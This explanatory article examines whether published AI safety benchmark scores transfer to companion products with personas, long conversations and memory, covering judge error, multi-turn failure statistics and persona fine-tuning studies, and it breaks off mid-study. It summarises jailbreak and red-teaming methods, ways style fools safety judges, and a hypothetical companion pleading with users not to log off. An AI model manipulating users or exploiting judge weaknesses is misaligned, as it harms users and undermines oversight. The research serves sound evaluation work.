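# Whether published safety scores hold for AI products with personas, long conversations and memory

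## What a published safety score measures and what a product adds

Safety benchmarks for language models are standardised tests of how often a model responds harmfully to requests. Developers, independent testers and industry bodies run them on new models and publish the results as a percentage, a grade or a leaderboard rank. Most of these results come from tests that give the model a single request, with no persona and no information about the user. Many products use the same models in more complex conditions. A companion app or an assistant with memory may give the model a name and a temperament, let one conversation run to hundreds of messages, and carry notes about the user from each session into the next.

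Suppose a company wants to build a companion app, in which a user talks for weeks or months with an invented friend. It has no model of its own, so it compares several on a public safety leaderboard and licenses the one with the best score. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) lists "model integrators", firms that put someone else's model into a product, as one of three audiences for the benchmark. Vidgen and colleagues wrote that these firms want to compare models, choose one and decide whether to add safety filters. The same paper limits the benchmark to a single use, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. A companion app is a different use, and how much the company can learn from the score depends on how the testers arrived at it.

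### From a set of prompts to a grade

In the basic procedure, testers write a set of harmful requests and send each one to the model in a fresh session. A judge, either a person or another model, labels the single response safe or unsafe. The score is the share of responses labelled unsafe. Researchers usually call this share the attack success rate (ASR) when the requests are jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but they also use the term for plain harmful requests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces the exercise to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The answer applies to that input, and any claim about other inputs needs further argument.

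AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a well-documented example. Version 1.0 of its safety test covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, privacy, hate, and professional advice given without a disclaimer. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official set of 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each category. Three suppliers were commissioned to write them in the voices of a naive user who asks outright and a knowledgeable user who adds a misleading pretext. (The AILuminate documents call these user types "personas", but the term does not refer to a role for the model.) An ensemble of language models then judges the responses. MLCommons keeps the ensemble's exact make-up secret so that nobody can use it to tune a system to a perfect score.

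MLCommons grades a system by comparing its percentage of unsafe responses with a reference rate. That rate is the worse score of the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system earns "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference rate, "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times the reference, "Fair" if it is above that but no more than three times the reference, and "Poor" if it is higher still. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, 0.1%, which allows no more than 12 unsafe responses on the official set.

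For example, a hypothetical model that gives 120 unsafe responses to the 12,000 prompts has a score of 1%. If the reference scores 1.5%, the model has two thirds of the reference's failures and is graded "Good". The same model would be "Very Good" against a reference of 2% and "Fair" against one of 0.6%. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, the reference will probably improve over time, which would make good grades harder to earn. The grade therefore compares a model with its contemporaries, and a company that wants to know how many bad responses to expect needs the underlying percentage. That percentage is also approximate, because MLCommons tuned the judge to let few unsafe responses through, and as a result it flags a good many safe ones. The resulting error band can span more than one grade.

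Version 1.0 of the benchmark tests one prompt and one response. According to the benchmark paper, this cannot capture hazards that emerge through extended dialogue, risks that depend on the context of a conversation, or the cumulative effects of repeated interaction. People typically use companion apps for extended, repeated conversation. The paper also warns that an expert attacker who adapts to a particular model would get a much higher unsafe rate. In an early trial, the testing firm PRISM Eval refined its prompts automatically and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked against one system were often weaker against another. These are preliminary results on a few systems, but they suggest that both a model's score and its ranking can depend on which prompts the testers use.

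Two of the judging rules matter for products with characters. The first lets a character in a story say things that the system may not say in conversation. For example, a model asked for a scene about a bank robbery can have one robber urge the other on. This rule is sensible when a user asks for fiction, but a companion is a fictional character who talks to a real person, so a judge could treat its lines as either fiction or conversation. The second rule counts direct erotic chat as a violation, but the standard also lets testers drop the sexual content category for products meant to include such content. Two companies could therefore run the same test on similar companion apps and count different things as failures.

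### What the public benchmarks cover in late 2026

HarmBench is older and also scores single responses to harmful requests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) included it in *HELM Safety*, a standard suite of five benchmarks that they ran on 24 models. They built the suite because safety testing was patchy. By March 2024, developers of leading models had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. HarmBench's basic form does not seem to have changed since then. Cisco (2026), which tested 15 models with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, still classes HarmBench and AILuminate as "single-turn by design".

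MLCommons has expanded AILuminate since version 1.0, but in September 2026 the menu on its website listed no benchmark for long conversations or for models in character. The four branches listed were Safety, Jailbreak, Agentic and Multimodal. The workstreams listed in MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* are similar, and none has multi-turn chat in its name. In mid-2026, MLCommons' description of the safety test still limited it to one human prompt and one machine response and excluded hazards that need a longer context.

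For jailbreak testing, the restriction is deliberate and there is a reasonable case for it. MLCommons (2026) recommends "controlled, single-turn, stateless evaluation", where stateless means that nothing carries over from one prompt to the next. The tester gives the model a request once in plain form and once with an attack wrapped around it, so any difference between the results is easy to attribute to the attack. MLCommons calls the drop in safety under attack the Resilience Gap. A model that is safe 80% of the time in the plain test and 60% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

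The jailbreak benchmark includes role-play as one family of attacks, but these attacks don't test the kind of character a product uses. In the attacks, a user sets up a role within a single prompt to get a harmful request past the safeguards. In a companion app, the company sets the role, the role lasts as long as the user keeps the app, and most users presumably have no harmful aim.

The newest public score has a similar limit. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Without the second share, a model that refused everything would score highest. The index's list of risk areas marks all of human-AI interaction as future scope, including deception, dark patterns (designs that steer people against their own interests)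 and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Some other safety tests do use multi-turn conversations. Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in attacking models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses single-turn and multi-turn attacks to test safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, this was 5.7% on the chemical test and 6.2% on the biological one. An attempt in the tracker can be a whole conversation, whereas in AILuminate it is one response, so the two kinds of percentage should not be compared directly. Among developers, Anthropic includes extended multi-turn conversations in its safety tests before releasing a model. However, neither weapons tests nor a developer's internal checks closely match the situation of a lonely user talking to an invented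 friend.

Consulting more leaderboards of the usual kind also doesn't help much. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors accounted for most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The benchmarks largely duplicate one another, so a company that sees its preferred model near the top of four lists may have learned little more than it did from the first.

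### One message through a product

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so each time the app has to resend everything the model should take into account, as one long piece of text. For example, a user might open an app one evening and type to Mara, an invented companion, "Thinking of skipping dinner again."

The app first assembles the input. It starts with the system prompt, the company's standing instructions, which might cover forbidden topics and what to do if a user seems to be in danger. It then adds the character description (Mara is 29, teases a little, and is always on the user's side) and a few notes it has just retrieved from earlier sessions. The conversation so far follows, but the app may cut the oldest messages or replace them with a summary because a model can only take in a limited amount of text. The new message comes last. In a single-turn benchmark, the input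 is often just one message, perhaps after a default system prompt.

The notes come from earlier sessions. Three weeks earlier, the user told Mara about a break-up and mentioned eating almost nothing since. When that session ended, a program (often a language model instructed to pick out lasting facts) saved a dated line such as "has barely eaten since the break-up" in a database. Many systems also store an embedding of the line, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When tonight's message arrives, the app computes an embedding for it too and pastes the few notes with the closest embeddings into the input. Simpler designs skip the search and paste in the same short profile of the user every time.

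Each of these steps can fail. The first program may record a passing joke as a fact or miss the information that mattered. The search may return a note about a favourite restaurant but not the one about eating. Even if the right note reaches the model, the response may not reflect it.

Without the note, the message about dinner is innocuous, and almost any friendly response would pass a safety test. Once the model can see the note, a breezy "go for it" from a character who is always on the user's side starts to look like encouragement of disordered eating, which AILuminate counts as a form of self-harm. But the note could just as well lead the model to respond carefully. A test of the same model without any memory or user information, called a stateless baseline, can't show which will happen, but it provides a score to compare with the result of a test with memory.

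The response then becomes part of the input for the next turn. If Mara lets something slip in the tenth message, that slip is part of the input for the eleventh. Each benchmark prompt starts a new conversation, so no earlier slip can carry over. A long conversation also gives a model many chances to fail, even if the risk at each turn stays the same.

Many products also put filters around the model. These are separate programs that check the user's message before it reaches the model or the response before it reaches the user. They are the main reason a product can be safer than its published score. If a bare model gives unsafe responses to 5% of harmful requests and an output filter catches four in five of those responses, the user sees unsafe responses to 1% of harmful requests. MLCommons therefore lists "bare models", which have no outside guardrails, separately from "AI systems". OECD's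 *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* explains that AI systems may include moderation filters and other safety mechanisms.

Other leaderboards mix the two. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, with whatever protection those include, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to approximate what a determined wrongdoer could access. For the company with the companion app, though, an open-weight model behind a good filter may do better than its ranking, while a proprietary model's score depends partly on protections that the app may not inherit. A filter that checks each response in isolation also has much the same limitation as a single-turn test, and would probably fail to block the remark about dinner.

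### Three senses of transfer

The question whether a score "holds" in a product can mean several things. Transfer of level means that the failure rate in the product is close to the published one. Transfer of ranking means that the model with the safer published score is also the safer one in the product. The two can come apart, as in these invented figures for the share of harmful requests that end in an unsafe response:

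| Case | Model | Published test | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level changes, ranking holds | A | 2% | 20% |
| | B | 4% | 30% |
| Level holds, ranking changes | A | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| | B | 2.3% | 2.1% |

In the first case Model A's failure rate rises by 18 percentage points, a relative increase of 900%. A company that planned its moderation and crisis procedures around 2% is badly underprepared, though it was still right to pick A. In the second case the company's plans are still sound. It picked the wrong model, but that adds only 0.3 percentage points to its failure rate. When failure rates barely change, only models that were nearly tied can switch places, and with error bands as wide as AILuminate's, a buyer should treat those models as tied anyway. A reversal does real damage only when failure rates also change a lot, and change more for some models than for others.

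Transfer of failure type means that the product's harms are of the kinds the published test looked for. Comparing failure rates cannot establish this. For example, Model A could fail 2% of the time in both settings, with the test failures all being instructions for crimes, while in the app Mara also pleads with users not to log off. AILuminate has no category for such pleading, so a judge applying its 12 hazards to the app's conversations would mark it as safe, and the company would conclude that its score had carried over perfectly.

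## When a score can be carried from one setting to another

A company that reads 2% in a published test and measures 10% in its own app can't yet tell whether the two numbers measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for attack success rates, using ideas from statistics and the social sciences. It gives the analogy of a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, but the researchers counted survivors after two years in one group and after three in the other. Recruiting more patients wouldn't make the percentages comparable, because they would still measure survival over different periods.

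An attack success rate estimates an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as an unsafe response, which population of requests the test represents, and the conditions under which the model receives them. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each test measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity).

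A test of a companion app deliberately adds a character, a history or a memory. The difference from the published score shows the effect of those additions only if everything else stays the same, though the wording doesn't have to be identical. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but separate material in English and French, and a companion test could likewise phrase its requests the way people talk to a friend. Even identical wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a benchmark no longer measures the same thing if a developer has trained a new model on its prompts.

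### Attempts, requests and judges

A jailbreak's success rate depends on how many attempts testers make and how they combine them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak against a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method. The study used one response per harmful request for the rival method but 392 for its own, and counted a success if the most promising of the 392 was unsafe. With that many attempts, a request that has a 1% chance of succeeding each time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a high randomness setting. At least one response was unsafe for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

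The requests can also differ. One set of 160 "harmful" prompts included ten on political activities, a category in which jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time against two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts against OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying with one would clearly break it, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Difficulty varies too, and testers rarely calibrate it across types of harm. If a published test contains blunt requests for help with crimes and a companion test contains quiet hints of distress, the gap between the two scores may reflect the requests more than the product.

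Judges make two kinds of error: they miss some unsafe responses and flag some safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is α, the judge's expected score is

measured rate = (catch rate × α) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − α)),

where the catch rate is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe ones that it flags. In an example from the paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. Yet it scores one system at 46% and the other at 60%, because it makes a different mix of errors on each.

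A character could produce the same kind of false gap. The table below uses invented figures for a model that gives 50 unsafe responses to 1,000 requests, with or without a character. On plain text, the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. In the second row, it wrongly flags 8% of safe responses because it flags some of the character's teasing or dark humour as harmful. In the last two rows, it catches only 50% of unsafe responses because it passes some harmful lines as fiction.

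| Test | Truly unsafe | Unsafe and flagged | Safe but flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 50 | 45 | 19 | 6.4% |
| In character, more false alarms | 50 | 45 | 76 | 12.1% |
| In character, more misses | 50 | 25 | 19 | 4.4% |
| In character, more misses, model truly worse | 100 | 50 | 18 | 6.8% |

In the second row, the measured rate almost doubles even though the model is as safe as before. In the last row, the model's true failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, but the measured rate barely changes. False alarms have such a large effect here because most responses are safe, so the judge has many more chances to flag a safe response than to miss an unsafe one.

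Testers can correct for this if people label a sample of responses from each setting. Rearranging the formula gives α = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate). For the second row, α = (12.1 − 8) / (90 − 8), or 5%. Validating a judge only on plain text would give the wrong error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system it scores, which they say jailbreaking studies rarely do.

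There is good evidence that style alone can mislead some judges, although it doesn't come from tests of characters. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed text before or after 600 model replies without changing the replies themselves. A one-line refusal before a harmful reply flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude's. Most of the eight judges' verdicts barely changed, so choosing the judge carefully would avoid much of the problem. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found judges fairly reliable on overt harms such as violence and unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. A companion's harmful lines may often be closer to bad advice than to open violence. Long conversations are no easier to judge. On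 the multi-turn benchmark *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges differed by about 30% in the attack success rates they gave the same two models.

A change of judge can also reverse a ranking. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge. If the first pair of scores had come from a leaderboard and the second from a product test, a reader might have wrongly attributed the reversal to the product.

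### What reviews of the benchmarks found

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 68% rely on isolated single-turn interactions, 81% test only for risks defined in advance, and 79% reduce safety mainly or entirely to a pass or fail rate. Only 34% state which risks they leave out. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative, but the margins are large enough that a few misclassified benchmarks would make little difference.

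Pass rates also don't account for how often each kind of request occurs in real use. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by the share of real queries that fall in the category. A model might fail on 2% of requests about self-harm and 2% of requests about malware. If one message in 100 on a companion app touches on self-harm and one in 10,000 on malware, then per million messages the model would fail on 200 about self-harm and 2 about malware. A coding assistant using the same model could have the reverse proportions. The benchmark alone therefore doesn't give either product's overall failure rate, even if the model behaves in both exactly as it did in the test.

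The same paper suggests treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. This caution is sensible, but the lower bound makes most sense for harmful requests to an unfiltered model, and even then it is a working assumption. Most real messages are harmless, so the failure rate per message is usually far below the failure rate per harmful request, as the paper's own multiplication implies. Output filters can lower it further.

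In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much of a benchmark's score comes from its prompts and how much from its scoring method, which includes the judge model and its instructions. They used five benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. They ran each set of prompts on 13 open models and scored every response with all five scoring methods. Each response was generated once and reused, so any difference between scores on the same prompts came from the scoring alone.

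On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same responses unsafe, and the other three scorers marked between 29% and 45%. Across the study, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did for eight of the 13 models. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

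Safety rankings were more stable at the top and bottom than in the middle. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models under every combination compared, and two models whose refusal training had been removed stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, a model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine rank positions, and two others, fine-tuned for medicine and finance, ranged over six. This is a problem for a company choosing a model, because it will already have ruled out the obviously unsafe ones. If it fine-tunes a model to play companions, the result is the kind of model whose rank was least stable. The 13 models are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier systems.

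Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether two benchmarks agree about the same harm. For each category, they measured how strongly model rankings correlated across different benchmarks, and compared this with how strongly rankings for different categories correlated within one benchmark. If a category measures something real, the first figure should be higher. For fraud it was slightly higher, at 0.84 against 0.81. For privacy the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, so a model's rank depended more on which benchmark was used than on the questions being about privacy. Political campaigning and the combined category of hate, harassment and violence showed the same pattern as privacy. Four of the ten categories passed the check, all by small margins. The results were worst in categories where harm depends heavily on context. Many of the harms a companion might do, such as encouraging isolation, presumably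 depend heavily on context too.

These problems concern harms that the benchmarks do test. Benchmarks cover few of the others, even for deliberate attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) mapped three leading attack benchmarks onto a grid of 24 combinations of target and technique. The three shared no cells and together covered at most six. A good score on any of them therefore gives little reason to expect a product's failures to be of the types that benchmark tests.

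### Repeated chances and erosion

Length creates a difference of its own. Suppose a model has a constant per-turn failure rate p, meaning that a conversation that has been safe so far has a chance p of becoming unsafe at the next turn, whatever came before. The chance of getting through one turn safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n turns is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

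1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each turn has an independent 2% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 2% over one turn, 18.3% over ten and 63.6% over 50, even though the model is no less safe at turn 50 than at turn 1. Counting responses would therefore give a failure rate of 2%, while counting 50-turn conversations would give 64%, and both would be right. To compare a multi-turn score with a single-turn one, it helps to convert it to a per-turn rate. If 30% of ten-turn conversations contain a failure, the equivalent constant rate is 1 − 0.7^(1/10), or about 3.5% per turn.

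Under these assumptions, conversation length never changes how models rank. Over 50 turns, a model with a per-turn failure rate of 1% has a 39.5% chance of failing at least once, compared with 63.6% for a model with a rate of 2%. The ratio between the two models' risks shrinks from 2 to 1.6. The formula overstates the risk if n includes turns that carry none. Published rates usually apply to harmful requests, and if only five of the 50 messages are harmful, the chance of a failure at 2% each is 9.6%.

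With erosion, p itself rises as the conversation goes on, perhaps because earlier replies have made a harmful one more likely or because the user presses harder. The total failure rate climbs with length whether p rises or stays constant, so a rising total is not evidence of erosion. *CompanionSafe* (2026), for instance, generates separate sets of dialogues with 1, 3, 5 and 7 turns and labels each dialogue as a whole, so its failure rate could grow with length in either case. To detect erosion, testers have to look at the per-turn rate, which is the share of conversations still safe before a given turn that fail at that turn.

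The failure rate at each turn, among conversations that have not yet failed, can also mislead when some conversations are harder than others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations are hard, with a constant 20% chance of failure per turn, and the other 900 never fail. At the first turn 20 conversations fail, a rate of 2%. At the second, 16 of the remaining 980 fail, or 1.6%. By the tenth turn only about 13 hard conversations are left among 913, and the rate is 0.3%. The rate falls because hard conversations leave the count when they fail, even though the risk in each remaining conversation is unchanged.

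The table compares the three cases, which would all produce the same single-turn score. In the erosion column, p starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points each turn.

| Turns | Constant 2% | Erosion | Mix of hard and easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 25.5% | 8.9% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 97.3% | 10.0% |

Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of a model's output and collected 49 responses to each harmful request. The average chance of success on a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest randomness settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. For the same average chance, more requests eventually succeed when the risk is spread across many of them than when it is concentrated in a few.

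If each conversation keeps its own constant failure rate per turn, and those rates average 2% at the first turn, the formula therefore gives a ceiling of 18.3% on the share of conversations that fail within ten turns, however the rates are distributed. If the measured share were higher, with the same kinds of request and an equally accurate judge, the per-turn rate must have risen in at least some conversations. A lower share wouldn't rule out erosion, because a mix of hard and easy cases could hide it.

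*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) offers a model in which failure need not be random. It represents the opening of a conversation as a vector A, good output as B and bad output as D. A language model's attention mechanism forms a weighted average of the text so far. In the paper's simplified account, the next output is whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with that average (roughly, whichever aligns with it more strongly).

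If the opening favours D, the output is bad at once. If it favours B, the first output is good and joins the text that the mechanism averages. Each further good output then changes the balance a little. When B has a larger dot product with D than with itself, which can happen if D is the longer vector, every good output adds some pull towards the bad. The number of good outputs before the conversation tips is

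n* = [(A·B − A·D) × e^(A·B/T)] / [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B/T)],

rounded up, where T is a scaling constant. The top line is the opening's pull towards good output and the bottom line is the pull towards bad output from each good one. If these were 6 and 2, the conversation would tip after three good outputs. For a longer history the top line gains a term for every earlier item, so what was said before, and in what order, can bring the tipping point forward or delay it.

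Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2, which dates from 2019. With borderline cases excluded, the formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 combinations of model and prompt. Most of the conversations tipped immediately, however, which makes this result less impressive. On a related measure that includes the borderline cases, always guessing "immediately" was right in 13 of 18 cases and the formula in 16. Johnson and Huo argue that the mechanism extends to large models, but their only evidence for this is that published results for ChatGPT-4o fit the general pattern. They also concede that safety training could in principle move B and D far enough apart to prevent tipping for a given kind of content.

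The model therefore gives no failure rate for a product, but it does give a reason to doubt the constant, independent p. With randomness turned down, the same conversation would tip at the same point every time, and its per-turn rate would be zero until then. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) accordingly describes tipping as a first crossing of a boundary. Across many conversations with different tipping points, the pooled rate could rise, fall or stay level, depending on how those points were distributed. A level rate across many users would thus be compatible with a fixed and predictable failure in each conversation.

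### Separating the causes

A product test that differs from the published one in character, history and memory all at once can show that failures have increased, but not why. To separate the causes, testers would keep the model version, requests, settings and definition of harm fixed and switch the three features on one at a time, in pairs and all together. With each feature either on or off, there are eight versions of the test:

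- no added features (the stateless baseline)
- character only, history only, or memory only
- character and history, character and memory, or history and memory
- all three

Each feature also makes the input longer, which might affect a model regardless of what the added text says. A fair test would therefore include controls of similar length, such as a bland system prompt instead of the character, small talk instead of the relevant history, and notes about favourite films instead of notes about the user's health. Testers would also need to check the judge's errors in every version.

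The hardest choice is what conversation should come before the final request. Giving every model the same scripted conversation allows a controlled comparison, but the script leaves out the slips each model would have made. Those slips are included if a simulated user (a language model playing the human) talks to each model live, though the conversations will then differ somewhat between models. Running both kinds of test would show how much a model's own earlier replies affect the result.

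Researchers have isolated the effect of conversation history in tests of accuracy. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions with the answer options either presented all at once or spread over several turns. Spreading them out reduced both accuracy and the models' willingness to hold back when the suggestions were wrong, by an average of up to 30%. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) used the same set of yes-or-no questions in conversations that varied in length and in how they were built up, and found that both factors had an effect. Both designs would also work with harmful requests, though neither result is a safety score.

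Testing the features only one at a time would miss any interaction between them, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether another is present. These invented unsafe rates show what an interaction might look like:

| | No history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| No character | 2% | 5% |
| With character | 4% | 15% |

The character alone adds 2 percentage points and the history alone adds 3. If the effects added up, the two together would give 7%. The actual rate is 15%, so the interaction is 8 points. Some researchers would expect the effects to multiply. The character doubles the rate and the history multiplies it by 2.5, so these researchers would expect 10% and would count an observed 10% as no interaction. Testers need to say which scale they are using. An interaction can also be protective, for instance if a character makes a model more careless but a remembered note about self-harm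 cancels the effect.

Interactions take a lot of data to detect because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four rates. With 1,000 independent requests in each cell of the table, the margin of error on the interaction is about 3 percentage points. The 8-point interaction would stand out, but a 2-point interaction could easily be noise. Using the same requests in every cell usually narrows the margin.

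A product feature can change the ranking of models only if some models react to it differently from others. If a character adds 3 points to every model's failure rate, or doubles every rate, the order stays the same. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found large differences in how models reacted to agent software, rather than to characters. He tested six leading models on four benchmarks, first directly and then inside three kinds of scaffold, which are programs that feed a model its tasks and handle its answers. One scaffold split each question into parts for separate calls to the model. On the same sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

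This was almost invisible in the averages. Over all six models, the share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.8% with direct access and 34.5% when Gringras pooled direct access with the three scaffolds. Part of the cause was that the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the models were no longer given quite the same test. Gringras built the test software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing, and asks for an independent replication. He concludes that developers have to test each configuration separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, he estimated that one combined score would reflect a model's safety across the benchmarks with a reliability of 0.25. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so such a score could be nearly worthless or quite good.

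## Experiments that give the same model a character

A company can give a licensed model a character by describing the character in the system prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the character talking. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), so the published score was measured on a different model from the one in the product. Researchers have found that both methods can lower refusal rates. The size of the drop depends on the character, the model and, at least for prompts, how long the conversation has run.

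### Characters added by training

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported an early large test of fine-tuning. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, for each of 95 characters in RoleBench, a public collection of role-playing material. They then measured how often the models refused the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a single-turn benchmark. The original model refused 98.46% of them, and the 95 copies refused 74.78% on average. The share of requests not refused rose from 1.54% to 25.22%, about sixteen times the original rate.

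Some of this drop may come from fine-tuning itself, which earlier research had shown can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. But the differences between characters suggest that the role matters too. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in a series of horror films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the copy trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The copies trained as Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%. All of these copies started from the same model with the same published score, so a company that offers many characters can't assume that a test of one covers the rest.

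The choice of model also made a large difference. Zhao and colleagues trained three models on ten characters each and averaged their refusal rates over three sets of harmful requests. The last column shows the results with their proposed remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT).

| Model | Before training | After ordinary role-play training | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
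| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

Before training, Llama 3 scored 0.8 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 on safety, a gap small enough for a buyer to treat as a tie. After ordinary role-play training, Llama 3 was 8.3 points behind. Gemma 2 was the safest of the three both before and after.

The results for jailbreaks were less consistent. Llama 3's average refusal rate fell from 78.8% to 46.1%, while Qwen2.5's rose from 45.6% to 47.3% and Gemma 2's from 30.4% to 35.9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that role-play training made the models worse at reading the ciphers and computer code that some jailbreaks use to hide a request. If they are right, the higher refusal rates come from this lost ability rather than greater caution.

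SaRFT starts by looking for training examples that might weaken safety. Each example consists of a request x and a response y in character. The method computes the probability that the original model would give response y under two different prompts. One prompt describes the character, and the other adds unsafe instructions to that description. SaRFT flags the example if

π_unsafe(y | x) > π_role(y | x),

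that is, if the response is more likely with the unsafe instructions than without them. (The paper first divides both probabilities by the original model's probability with no prompt and takes logarithms, but this doesn't affect which is larger.) The training then minimises

L = L_CE + λ × L_KL.

L_CE falls as the model gets better at reproducing the character's lines. L_KL applies only to the flagged examples and grows as the model's output moves away from the original model's. λ sets the weight of this penalty.

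SaRFT restored 64% of the refusals that Llama 3 had lost, 82% for Qwen2.5 and 56% for Gemma 2, while the quality of the role-play stayed about the same. On Llama 3, most of the gain seems to have come from the penalty rather than from how the examples were chosen. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to random examples, the refusal rate still rose from 73.0% to 82.9%, compared with 87.1% when they applied it to the flagged examples. An alternative called ROSE, which intervenes while the model is writing its response, raised the refusal rate to 94.5% but kept less than half of the improvement in role-play. A company would have to give up some safety or some of the character, at least with these methods and on models of at most nine billion parameters.

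A company might avoid the problem by using only a character prompt, but it has a commercial reason to train the model. A character prompt alone raised Llama 3's role-play score from 19.6 to 21.5, whereas training raised it to 27.3. Zhao and colleagues did not report a refusal rate for the character prompt alone.

### Characters added by prompt

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested characters that existed only in the prompt. They used seven models, from four-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The eight fictional characters included Gaston and Queen Catherine again, the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000, and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. The researchers gave each model a description of the character and instructed it to stay in the role and not reveal that it was an AI, even if asked. They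 compared the results with those of the same model without a character.

The dialogues ran to 102 exchanges and were either interviews or tasks. In the interviews, the user asked questions that GPT-4o had written in advance about the character's life and opinions. In the task dialogues, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. Every model received the same user messages but wrote its own replies, so any slips it made stayed in its conversation history.

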